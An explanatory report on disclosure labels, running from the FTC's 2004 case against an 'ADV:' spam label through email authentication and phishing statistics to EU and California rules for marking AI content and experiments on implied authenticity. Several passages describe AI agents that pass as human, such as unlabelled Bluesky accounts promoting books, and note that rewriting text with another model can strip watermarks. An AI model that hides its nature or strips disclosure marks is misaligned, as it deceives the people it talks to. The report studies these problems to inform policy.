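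The laws also had little time to work. Fourteen of the 20 states passed their label requirements in 2003, by the FTC's count, so the CAN-SPAM Act overrode those 14 laws within a year. Spam grew from 8% of email in January 2001 to 65% in July 2004, according to figures from the filtering firm Brightmail cited by the Congressional Research Service (2006). This growth is weak evidence against labels because most of it came before most of the laws.

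### One victory in court

California brought its first case under the 1998 law in September 2002, Datamation reported. Legal doubts may explain some of the delay, because a trial court had ruled the law unconstitutional in a private lawsuit before an appeals court upheld the law in 2002. The state sued PW Marketing and its owners, Paul Willis and Claudia Griffin, who had sent millions of emails selling $39 guides to spamming and lists of addresses. One charge was that the emails lacked the "ADV:" label, according to the Associated Press' *Firm Fined $2M In Calif. Anti-Spam Case* (2003).

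The owners never appeared in court, and in October 2003 the judge ordered them to pay $2 million by default. The FTC found no other case that a state with a label law had won under its general spam statute. Even this win may have had nothing to do with the label requirement. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *California Court Issues First Anti-Spam Judgment* (2003) lists the provisions that the court found the defendants had broken. They include the ones on false advertising and on violating a mail service's terms, but not the one on labels. It is unclear whether California ever collected the money.

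Missouri included labelling violations in two lawsuits but couldn't serve the defendants with court papers. Illinois, Kansas and Maine also told the FTC that they had trouble identifying and locating spammers. Several other states said the federal law had overridden theirs before they could file a case.

### Labels in other countries

In 2001, South Korea began requiring advertisers to label their email with the Korean equivalent of "ADV". Many senders wrote it with irregular characters, such as "A*D*V*", which people could still read but filters looking for the exact label would miss. The legislature banned such alterations in 2002, but spam didn't decrease. That December, the legislature also required an "@" symbol in the subject line, raised fines and added criminal penalties. The FTC knew of no study of whether the new rules worked. Japan began requiring a label of five characters and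 a star in 2002, and the available data suggested that spam didn't decrease there either.

Britain required advertisers to make unsolicited email clearly identifiable, for example with an "ADV:" prefix. A parliamentary group reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the country didn't comply, even when the senders considered themselves law-abiding.

### Why the FTC advised against a national label

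The FTC's commissioners voted 4–1 to advise against a national label. They expected lawful marketers to obey the rule and spammers to ignore it, so a filter that removed labelled mail would remove the wrong messages. If an inbox received 40 personal messages, 20 lawful advertisements and 40 frauds, the filter would remove only the advertisements, raising the share of frauds from 40% to 50%. The FTC also warned that recipients who rarely saw a label might be unsure whether an unlabelled message was safe. An AT&T representative told the agency that filtering on labels would drive email marketing out of legitimate channels, which would leave even fewer senders willing to identify themselves.

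Mail services already had better tools that didn't need the sender's cooperation. They blocked servers known for spam, and they used customers' complaints to learn which words were common in it. Microsoft said in June 2004 that its filter was stopping 95% of the spam sent to Hotmail. Labels also wouldn't save much money, because a mail server has to receive a message before it can read the subject line.

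Some supporters hoped labels would at least help prosecutors, and Arizona legislators thought a missing label would make violations easier to prove. But the FTC didn't need help with that, because spam usually broke several other rules visibly. In a separate study of whether to offer rewards for tracking down spammers, the FTC named three hurdles: finding the sender, proving that the sender was legally responsible, and collecting any money. Labels don't help with the first or the last. The FTC preferred to encourage email authentication, which might make senders easier to trace. CAUCE, an anti-spam campaign group, agreed that none of the label laws had been effective.

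### The dissent

Commissioner Jon Leibowitz accepted that labels would do little about fraud, but thought his colleagues were answering the wrong question. He thought Congress had asked about convenience for consumers who didn't want advertising even from honest companies. He cited a survey in which 82% of respondents didn't welcome unsolicited bulk email even from a legitimate business. In the inbox above, someone who wants no advertising has 20 fewer messages to delete, no matter how many fraudulent ones remain.

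He also argued that labels would become more useful as filters improved, because filters that caught more fraudulent spam would leave a larger share of mail from marketers who would obey the rule. He did not expect mail services to delete labelled mail automatically, since few had done so under the state laws. He thought marketers who wanted to avoid the label might offer people a reason to sign up for their mail.

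Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour agreed with much of this but voted with the majority, because consumers could already set filters to block advertising. Her objection is the hardest for Leibowitz to answer, since he conceded that those filters existed and argued only that a label would be an additional tool.

### The label for sexually explicit email

Congress had already required one national label, a warning on sexually explicit commercial email, through the CAN-SPAM Act. From 19 May 2004, an FTC rule required the subject lines of these emails to begin with "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:". Senders also had to keep the explicit material out of the part of the message that a recipient sees first, unless the recipient had agreed to receive it. Violators could face prison and fines of up to $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations, according to the FTC (2004).

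Compliance was better than with "ADV" but still poor. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) reports that one large mail service examined two months of sexually explicit email in 2005, before filtering, and found the label on 25% of it. This figure comes from a single company, and the FTC knew of no reliable statistics on compliance. Compliance with other parts of the Act was worse. Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports that the security firm MX Logic sampled 10,000 spam messages a week during 2004 and found that 97% broke the law.

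The amount of sexually explicit email also fell. At one major mail service, it went from 23% of incoming email in early 2004 to 6% a year later. The FTC thought law enforcement and better filters had probably both contributed, but couldn't attribute the fall to any one cause. A lawyer for an internet industry group told the agency that marketers had become more worried about prosecution. If so, some senders may have stopped sending these emails rather than label them.

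*Canning Spam* (Fallows, 2005) reports that the FTC filed its first case under the rule in January 2005 and that a court froze the defendants' assets within ten days. In July the agency announced cases against seven companies that had paid other people to send the email through what it called "affiliate marketing" programs. The FTC argued that whoever pays for a message is responsible for it. Four cases settled immediately for a total of $1.159 million. The FTC later settled with TJ Web Productions for $465,000 and, according to a separate FTC announcement, with Cyberheat for $413,000. The settlements totaled about $2 million and required the companies to monitor their affiliates.

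The seventh company, Impulse Media, went to trial in Seattle. Chief Marketer's *Stunner* reported that the jury unanimously found it not responsible for hundreds of messages that its affiliates had sent. Impulse Media said that it banned spam in its terms and expelled affiliates who sent any. The government replied that affiliates didn't have to read the terms and could sign up again after being expelled, according to Techdirt's *Court Says Porn Company Not Responsible For Spam Sent By Affiliates* (2008). So the FTC could often reach the company paying an anonymous sender, but a company that banned spam and had some record of enforcing the ban might escape liability.

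### How bots differ from spam

Operators of deceptive agents have the same reason as spammers to leave off a label, and they can be just as hard to find. The companies that pay them may be easier to reach. A regulator could pursue insurers that buy leads from a call centre that uses hidden bots, as the FTC pursued companies that paid for spam. The insurers might then defend themselves as Impulse Media did, by pointing to a contract that forbids hidden bots.

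But a recipient who opens an advertisement can see what it is, so an "ADV:" label saved only a moment's reading. Someone who chats with a convincing bot may never find out that it is one unless it is labelled. This also makes violations of a bot-labelling rule harder to prove. An FTC investigator could see at a glance that a spam message lacked "ADV:", but an investigator looking at an unlabelled account must first establish that it is a bot.

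Filters are also a weaker substitute for labels with AI than they were with spam. By 2005, mail services could catch most spam without any labels, but software that looks for AI in conversations makes far more mistakes.

Spammers also wrote their own messages, and nobody else could add the label for them. The provider of an AI agent's model can often build in disclosure, unless the operator runs an open-weight model privately.

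Honest bot operators may also lose less by labelling than email marketers did. Most people didn't want unsolicited advertising from anyone, but many accept a labelled bot on a shop's website, where Tannenbaum's disclosed sales agent did as well as human staff. Bots that contact strangers to sell something are much closer to spam. An operator that would lose most of its sales by disclosing, as in the 2019 loan experiment, has nearly as much reason not to disclose as the senders who left off "ADV:" had.

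## What did email authentication fix, and what did it leave alone?

The FTC preferred email authentication to a spam label. Authentication is a technical check that a message comes from the sender it names. Unlike a label, it starts with honest senders, who prove their identity so that mail services can be more suspicious of everyone else. This works well against people who forge someone else's address, but deceivers can also authenticate messages from their own addresses.

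### One message, three checks

Suppose the mattress shop emails an order confirmation to a customer who uses Gmail. The shop's domain is the part of its address after the @ sign. The basic email protocol dates from 1982 and has no way to check that a sender controls the domain in its address, so anyone could once send mail in the shop's name, which engineers call spoofing.

Each message carries two sender addresses. Customers see the one in the "From" line but rarely see the other, a return address that mail servers use to send back mail they can't deliver.

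SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the return address. Gmail looks up that address's domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, where the shop has listed the servers that may send its mail. If the server delivering the message is on the list, SPF passes. If it isn't, the result depends on how firmly the shop has ruled out other servers.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the shop's server signs each message with a secret key, and the shop publishes the matching public key in the DNS. Gmail uses the public key to confirm that the signature belongs to the shop's domain and that nobody changed the signed parts of the message on the way.

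A forged message can pass both checks. A fraudster can register a domain, list their own server in its SPF record, and use that domain in the return address while writing the shop's address in the From line. SPF passes because the server is authorized to send mail for the fraudster's domain.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. A message passes only if the domain in its From line matches a domain that has passed SPF or DKIM. Engineers call this match alignment. The fraudster's message fails because its From line names the shop's domain, and only the fraudster's own domain has passed SPF or DKIM.

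The shop also uses DMARC to publish a policy for messages that fail authentication. It can ask receivers to do nothing, quarantine the message (usually in the spam folder) or reject it. It can also ask for reports on who is sending mail in its name. The receiver makes the final decision. Gmail generally follows the domain's policy but weighs other factors, and it may reject a failing message even if the domain has no policy, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

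DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* explains why genuine mail fails these checks too. If the customer's work account automatically forwards mail to Gmail, SPF fails because the forwarding server isn't on the shop's list. A mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. An invoicing service may pass SPF and DKIM for its own domain but fail DMARC because the From line names the shop. A receiver that rejected every message that failed would lose some genuine mail.

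Passing the three checks confirms only the domain an email came from. Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* (2023) points out that a fraudster can still pass by registering a domain that looks like the shop's, or by putting the shop's name in front of an unrelated address. Someone who has broken into the shop's real account can pass too. The letting agency's emails from "Anna" would pass whether Anna was a person or a bot.

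### Spammers signed up early

In September 2004, the security firm CipherTrust reported in a press release, *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard*, that 34% more spam than legitimate email was passing SPF, and that a spam message was three times as likely to pass SPF as to fail it. The firm had analysed mail sent between May and August to companies that used its filter. About a year later, Techdirt's *Spammers Continue To Be The Biggest (By Far) Supporters Of Email Authentication* reported that spam made up 84% of email using SPF and 83% of email using Sender ID, a related standard that Microsoft supported. Techdirt didn't name the study behind these figures.

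Most of the mail that passed SPF was spam, partly because most email was spam. Brightmail put spam's share of all email at 65% in July 2004. If CipherTrust's customers received the same mix, they got 86% more spam than legitimate mail, so a legitimate message was still about 1.4 times as likely as a spam message to pass SPF. With the same mix, the 84% figure would instead mean that a spam message was nearly three times as likely as a legitimate one to use SPF.

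Spammers adopted SPF because anyone who owns a domain can publish an SPF record by adding a line of text. An honest firm often has more work to do, because it has to find every newsletter tool, help desk and invoicing service that sends mail in its name. SPF also allows only ten DNS lookups per check, and firms that use five or more outside services often exceed that limit without noticing. So SPF was often easier for deceivers to set up than for honest senders, when a useful credential should be harder for deceivers to get.

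Spammers also had a reason to adopt Sender ID. According to Techdirt, Microsoft was preparing to send mail without it to the spam folder, so spammers who adopted it could avoid this filtering, while some honest senders who had not adopted it would be caught.

CipherTrust argued that SPF was still useful because it stopped spoofing. A spammer can publish a record for their own domain but not for a bank's, so SPF makes it harder to use the bank's domain in the return address. On its own, SPF doesn't stop the spammer from putting the bank's address in the From line. CipherTrust's press release gave no figures on how much spoofing SPF had stopped.

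### Mail services make authentication a condition of delivery

Domains were slow to adopt email authentication while it was voluntary. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, cite a study that found SPF records on about 37% of the million most popular domains in 2014. Their scan found them on 60% in 2023. Many records were too loose to offer much protection. Across the 12 million domains they scanned, 34.7% allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail, and a fraudster who can use one of those addresses can pass SPF in the domain's name. The researchers emailed 111,951 operators whose records had errors or weak settings. Two weeks later, operators had corrected only 3.3% of the entries.

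Large mail services could put more pressure on senders, because they could refuse to deliver their mail. In 2022, Gmail began to require some form of authentication for all messages sent to its users. As with the credentials in the hundred-account example, this was practical because most honest senders already authenticated their mail. TechRadar's *Security measures successfully reducing online spam and phishing* had reported that 91.4% of non-spam mail to Gmail came from authenticated senders.

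Gmail added stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. They apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, counting all mail from the same main domain. A sender who reaches that number once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must:

- pass both SPF and DKIM, with at least one matching the domain in the From line
- publish a DMARC policy, even if it only asks receivers to do nothing
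- let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click
- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft's Outlook.com followed in May 2025. In November 2025, Gmail began rejecting more non-compliant mail, either temporarily or permanently. None of these services needed to find out who a sender was or take them to court.

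Google says the rules have worked. In October 2023, Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had fallen by 75% since the 2022 rule. A year later, Google said the number had fallen by 65% after the bulk-sender rules, senders had sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures from Forbes.

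These are Google's own figures, and outsiders can't check them. The 265 billion equals only about 18 days of blocked mail, since Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day.

More importantly, the figures count unauthenticated messages, not fraudulent ones. The number falls when an honest firm fixes its settings, when a spammer gives up, and when a spammer starts authenticating. Google has also reported that Gmail users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of one holiday season than a year earlier, but its *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits new security features in general, not the sender rules.

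Many firms did only what the rules required. Valimail, which sells authentication services, found that most email marketers published a DMARC policy that asks receivers to do nothing about failures, and didn't ask for reports. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports an August 2026 scan of 99,300 popular domains. It found a DMARC policy on 58.1% of them, and 64.0% of those policies asked receivers to quarantine or reject failures. So only about 37% of all the domains asked receivers to act against forgeries. Some of the others may never send email, but a fraudster can still forge them.

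### How much phishing passes?

In phishing emails, attackers pose as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Estimates of how many of these emails pass authentication vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things.

Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) studied more than 800,000 phishing emails and about 4 billion clean ones that reached companies using Microsoft's Office 365, in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*. The security firm Darktrace counts the phishing its software detects for customers. Security Magazine reported its 2024 figure, and Darktrace (2026) published a newer one. Cloudflare, which filters email for companies, published figures in its 2023 report and in a later threat report (Cloudflare, 2026). TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) includes Cloudflare's public statistics on all the mail it scans.

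| Source | Emails counted | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo, Young and colleagues | Phishing delivered to companies | January 2020, with similar results to January 2021 | 10.4% passed DMARC, against 30.0% of clean mail |
| Cloudflare | Unwanted messages | May 2022 to May 2023 | 89% passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC |
| Security Magazine, on Darktrace | 17.8 million phishing emails | Published August 2024 | 62% passed DMARC |
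| Darktrace | 32 million phishing emails | 2025 | 70% passed DMARC |
| Cloudflare | 450 million screened emails | Published 2026 | 46% failed DMARC |
| TechnologyChecker, on Cloudflare | All scanned mail | July to September 2026 | 89.3% passed DMARC, 5.5% failed and 5.3% had no policy |

The 89% figure is the highest for phishing or other unwanted mail because it counts any message that passes at least one of the three checks. It therefore includes forgeries that pass SPF for the fraudster's own domain but fail DMARC.

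The academic study has the lowest figure, and it is the only one that compares phishing with clean mail from the same inboxes. Rejecting everything that failed DMARC would have stopped nine in ten phishing emails, but also seven in ten clean ones. About 10% of each group passed both SPF and DKIM. When the researchers built a phishing detector, the authentication results were its least useful inputs. Pass rates may have been low partly because three-quarters of the companies sent incoming mail through an outside filter first, which can break SPF just as forwarding does.

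Timing probably explains much of the gap between that study and Darktrace's figures. The academic data end in January 2021, before Gmail required authentication, so phishers had less reason to authenticate their messages. Darktrace's rise from 62% to 70% fits this explanation, although the firm's customers and methods may have changed between the two reports. Darktrace's sample probably also leans towards messages that pass authentication, because mail services can reject forgeries of well-protected domains before Darktrace sees them. But the academic study also covered only delivered mail, so this filtering can't explain the whole gap.

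Cloudflare's 46% is hard to interpret because its report doesn't make clear whether the 450 million emails were all the mail it screened or only suspicious messages. DMARCPulse assumed they were all the mail and concluded that almost half of the world's email fails DMARC, but Cloudflare's own statistics show that about 6% of scanned mail failed in the third quarter of 2025. Cloudflare also processed about 13 billion emails in the year to May 2023, and its report on that period sampled 250 million malicious ones. The 450 million therefore looks more like a count of flagged messages. If so, roughly half of the flagged messages didn't fail DMARC, which is closer to Darktrace's result.

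The newest figures come from different firms, so they give only a rough idea of how much a DMARC pass lowers the risk that an email is malicious. Of every 1,000 emails that Cloudflare scanned in the third quarter of 2026, about 107 were malicious, and 893, including some of the malicious ones, passed DMARC. If 70% of the malicious emails passed, as in Darktrace's sample, then 75 of the 893 passing emails were malicious, or 8.4%, which is barely below the 10.7% for all emails. Of the 107 that didn't pass, 32 were malicious, or 30%. A recipient should therefore be warier of an email that doesn't pass, though most such emails are still honest.

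### A name that can earn a reputation

Authentication also helps filters indirectly. It shows a mail service which domain really sent a message, so the service can attach complaints to the right one. Without it, a filter might block the mattress shop's domain because of complaints about a forger's messages, or let a forger's messages through because of the shop's good record.

Gmail does this with its users' spam reports. It asks bulk senders to keep their rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 5 reports per 5,000 messages. Above that, their mail is less likely to reach inboxes, and at 0.3%, or 15 reports, it is even less likely to. Senders above 0.3% also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until their rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

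A fraudster can start again with a new domain, but reputation makes this more expensive. Suppose a domain costs $10. If filters block it after 10,000 messages, the fraudster pays a tenth of a cent per message. If they block it after 100, he pays ten cents. A forger who could use other people's domains would pay nothing. Filters can also distrust domains that have no history, though this also hurts honest new firms, which Google advises to increase their email volume gradually.

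Many phishers use new domains. In Cloudflare's data for 2022–23, 30% of unwanted emails involved domains registered or taken over in the previous 48 hours. Darktrace counted more than 1.6 million phishing emails from newly created domains in 2025, about 5% of its total. Cloudflare also describes more patient attackers, who register a domain weeks in advance and set up authentication. They email links to a harmless web page on a Sunday morning, when filters find nothing wrong, and add a fake login page that evening, before employees return to work.

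Attackers can also send phishing through services with good reputations. Cloudflare's 2026 report says they often use commercial services such as Amazon SES and SendGrid, which many companies' filters trust. In the academic study, 31% of the phishing came from three networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. These networks also sent about 60% of the clean mail, so a filter couldn't simply block them. Attackers who used less reputable networks often didn't stay on them. Of the 132 networks that sent an unusually high share of phishing in at least one of the three months studied, only nine did so in all three.

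Reputation therefore has to change as quickly as senders do. Luo, Young and colleagues built a detector that continually updated its record of how much phishing each network sent. Over four and a half months of real use, it found 3–5% more attacks that the company's other detectors had missed. The gain was modest, and the detector tracked networks instead of authenticated domains, but the result shows that a sender's record can reveal attacks that a message's content doesn't.

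Reputation could also restrain bot operators. If the letting agency's Anna sent thousands of unwanted emails, a mail service could divert the agency's mail to spam without working out whether Anna was a bot. Signatures for AI agents, which let a website recognise an agent when it returns, rely on the same idea. But a reputation based on complaints doesn't help when a deceptive agent is so convincing that nobody complains.

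### Signed phone calls

Phone companies have a similar system for caller numbers, STIR/SHAKEN, which large American carriers have had to use on the internet-based parts of their networks since June 2021. The carrier that puts a call onto the network signs it and gives it a grade. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, a B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it knows only where the call entered its network. The carrier at the other end checks the signature. As with email, the signature can help confirm the number but not the caller's honesty, so scammers can rent real numbers from a carrier that will sign their automated calls. Honest calls can also arrive unsigned, because older equipment along the route drops the signature. Even an A is only as reliable as the carrier that gives it. In January 2024, voters in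 New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had given the calls an A although the caller had no right to use the number displayed, later paid $1 million to settle the case with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator.

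## Does labelling synthetic content make unlabelled content look human?

The signature on a phone call can show which carrier vouches for the number, but not whether the voice is human. Labelling rules address this by requiring a mark on the synthetic voice, picture or text itself, and both the EU and California have had such rules since August 2026. Critics fear that people who get used to labels will assume that anything unlabelled is human or genuine, an inference researchers call implied authenticity. Several experiments have found this effect, but it was small where they measured its size.

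### How labels get lost

The simplest label is a notice that people can see or hear without software, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. Anyone can remove it by cropping the picture or cutting the sentence.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content. Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn and others have adopted a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), in which software adds signed metadata recording the tool that made the file and any later edits. The signature makes this record hard to forge but doesn't keep it attached to the file. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that a screenshot removes the record, and that it may also be lost when people share the file through a platform that doesn't support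 the standard.

A watermark hides a statistical pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a picture, the AI system makes tiny changes across the pixels. In text, it slightly favours some words over others that would fit equally well, and a detector checks whether the favoured words turn up more often than they would by chance. Heavy editing can destroy the pattern, and so can asking another model to rewrite the text. A message of a dozen words contains too few word choices to show any pattern.

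Marks often get lost even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded content that carried standard AI marks. The platforms labelled only 61% of it and commonly stripped the marks. They had also labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit.

### What the EU and California require

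| Rule | Who has to obey | What they have to do | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers | Put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Firms and professionals that use AI | Visibly label deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
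| California, SB 942 | Providers with over a million monthly users | Hide a mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California, AB 853 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Show users any standard marks, and not knowingly strip them | 1 January 2027 |
| California, AB 853 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that don't mark their output | 1 January 2027 |
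| California, AB 853 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users mark what they record as coming from that device | 1 January 2028 |

Article 50(2) doesn't prescribe a technique. The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Providers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply, and may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

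Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act and the code, explains that signatories must use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for images, audio, video and document files such as PDFs. They must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. For now, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try each provider's tool in turn. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the code requires providers to make their tools work together by 2 February 2027.

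Text in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). If the letting agency's Anna writes "Yes, the flat is still free on Friday", her provider can follow the code without marking the message. Providers may also restrict the detection tool for longer chat text to experts such as journalists and researchers, because it is less reliable. California's law doesn't cover text. These rules therefore do little to help someone tell whether a stranger's messages come from a bot, though they could help more with a profile photo or voice note that the stranger sends.

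Article 50(4) applies to whoever publishes the content. A firm that posts a deepfake must add a label people can see or hear without a tool, because the provider's hidden mark isn't enough. Text needs a label only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, and not if a person has properly reviewed it or an editor is responsible for it. The Act exempts people who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons, but not those who regularly earn money from them. A professional scammer would therefore have to label deepfakes, but is unlikely to.

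California relies more on companies that regulators can find. A provider that licenses its system to another firm must cancel the licence within 96 hours if it learns that the firm has disabled the hidden marks, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Fines are $5,000 per violation, and under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) each day counts as a new violation. In August 2026, the legislature was considering SB 1000, a bill that would extend the law to providers with fewer than a million users.

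Unlike most other disclosure rules, the rule for download sites affects open-weight models. A site that complies will stop offering systems that don't mark their images, video and audio, but anyone who downloads a system can still remove the marking.

### The disclosure paradox

astral100, a Bluesky account that identifies itself as an AI agent, argued in a February 2026 post, *The Disclosure Paradox*, that labels can help the bots they were supposed to expose. Once people are used to honest agents labelling themselves, they start to read a missing label as "must be human", so the more reliably honest agents comply, the more trustworthy the deceptive ones look. The FTC had a similar worry about spam.

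The post recommends treating a label as useful and the absence of one as "meaningless". Platforms should keep looking for deceptive accounts by their behaviour and connections. They also shouldn't restrict labelled agents more than unlabelled ones, since that would reward agents for hiding.

In a follow-up in May 2026, astral100 estimated that about 59% of the agents it had tracked on Bluesky carried the network's bot label. It gave examples of why the label isn't enough. In one group of unlabelled accounts, supposed nurses and parents chatted with each other about shifts and hiking, apparently to promote one member's books. Another account carried the label but posted near-identical critiques of strangers' art every two minutes, and its website sold digital tokens. The label didn't disclose that the account was trying to sell something. Another said in its profile that it was a bot but didn't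 use the official label, so a filter that checked only for the label would miss it. astral100 acknowledges an interest in arguing that ordinary labels fall short, because it is developing its own labelling service.

### Is a missing label really meaningless?

Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots, and 59 of the bots are labelled. Of the 941 unlabelled accounts, 41 are bots, or 4.4%. Without any labels, the chance that a given account was a bot would be 10%. A missing label is therefore quite informative, and someone who followed astral100's advice literally would be more than twice as suspicious of unlabelled accounts as they should be.

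But people usually worry about deceptive bots, not all bots. Suppose 30 of the 41 unlabelled bots are deceptive, and the operators of the other 11 never got round to labelling them. Without labels, 30 of 1,000 accounts were deceptive bots, or 3%. With labels, 30 of the 941 unlabelled accounts are, or 3.2%, because only honest bots have left the group, as in the hundred-account example. So astral100's advice is nearly right for someone who only wants to avoid being deceived, though a missing label very slightly raises the chance that an account is a deceptive bot.

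It is a mistake to treat a missing label as proof of a human, and so to act as if the 4.4% or the 3.2% were zero. The size of the mistake depends on what share of bots carry labels, and 59% is probably too high. astral100 could count only agents it had recognised as agents, which would leave out the best-hidden ones. If it missed as many agents as it found, and none of the missed ones carried labels, only about 30% of all agents were labelled.

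People also lean towards assuming a human author when nothing is labelled. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit art they liked to humans, whatever its source. A deceptive agent that writes charming messages may benefit from the same habit.

### What experiments have found

The idea of implied authenticity comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people believe unmarked headlines more, which they called the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, a warning lowered belief in a headline by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in headlines without a warning rose by about 0.011, roughly a third as much. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports these figures and tests whether AI labels have the same effect.

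In an April 2025 experiment, 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Either label lowered the rating of a labelled image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

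Most of that rise came from real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to settle whether the two increases really differ. If this pattern holds, labels raise the ratings of real photographs more than those of unlabelled fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn, however, that even a small increase could matter across a whole social network, where many fakes will never carry a label.

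*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger study, also found implied authenticity. In its two survey experiments, 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some of the AI content carried labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share the labelled posts, even when the claims were true.

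Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims beside AI images when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. But those who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images and less likely to believe true claims beside AI images. Labels didn't affect belief in true claims beside human-made images. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They averaged 0.41 on a scale where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 for those who saw no labels. Labels didn't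 change how confident participants felt.

Participants seemed to read the label as "false" and its absence as "true". Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that they may have trusted the platform to label anything false, or that the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as attaching a real photograph to the wrong event. A scammer who steals a real person's photos might benefit in the same way, because real photos wouldn't need a label.

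Participants relied on labels even though they doubted them. About 67% of the people who saw only correct labels thought some AI images had gone unlabelled, though the wording of the question may have encouraged that answer. In the group with wrong labels, people still followed the label when the image was AI-generated.

Not every experiment found that missing labels reassure people. A 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, which labelled news headlines instead of images, found no such effect, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who believed the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter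 and rated the outlet's quality lower, even when the photograph was real. So some people already doubt real images, and a missing label doesn't restore their trust.

The effects on labelled content vary even more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article but did not raise general concern about misinformation, in a sample of 3,861 people designed to represent British adults. Li, Yang and Yu found no significant overall effect on credibility among 236 people. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages shifted views by almost ten percentage points, and labelling them as AI-generated made no difference. Most participants believed the labels, according to Hedrih's *Slapping an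 "AI-generated" label on political messages* (2026).

In Lin and Zhang's experiment with 433 people, an AI label made correct science posts seem less credible and, according to The Debrief, made false ones seem more credible. Labelling a post could therefore reduce readers' trust in an honest science writer and increase their trust in a liar.

These experiments all used images, articles or short posts, and most asked people to judge them in a survey. None tested whether labelling some accounts makes people assume the others are human, so applying the results to bots involves some guesswork. A missing label may matter less to someone who has chatted with a stranger for a week, because they have many other clues. But a platform's bot label describes the sender directly, so its absence may suggest "human" more strongly than a missing label on a picture suggests "true".

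Teaching people to ignore a missing label may not work either. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Höltervennhoff and colleagues still recommend that platforms explain what labels mean, but call for research on whether explanations prevent the side effects.

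### When most content involves AI

The safest assumption about an unlabelled item changes as AI content becomes more common. The table shows the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-generated, assuming that nobody labels human work as AI-generated by mistake. The 33% and 61% come from the audit of the four platforms, and the 95% represents a much better system than any of them had.

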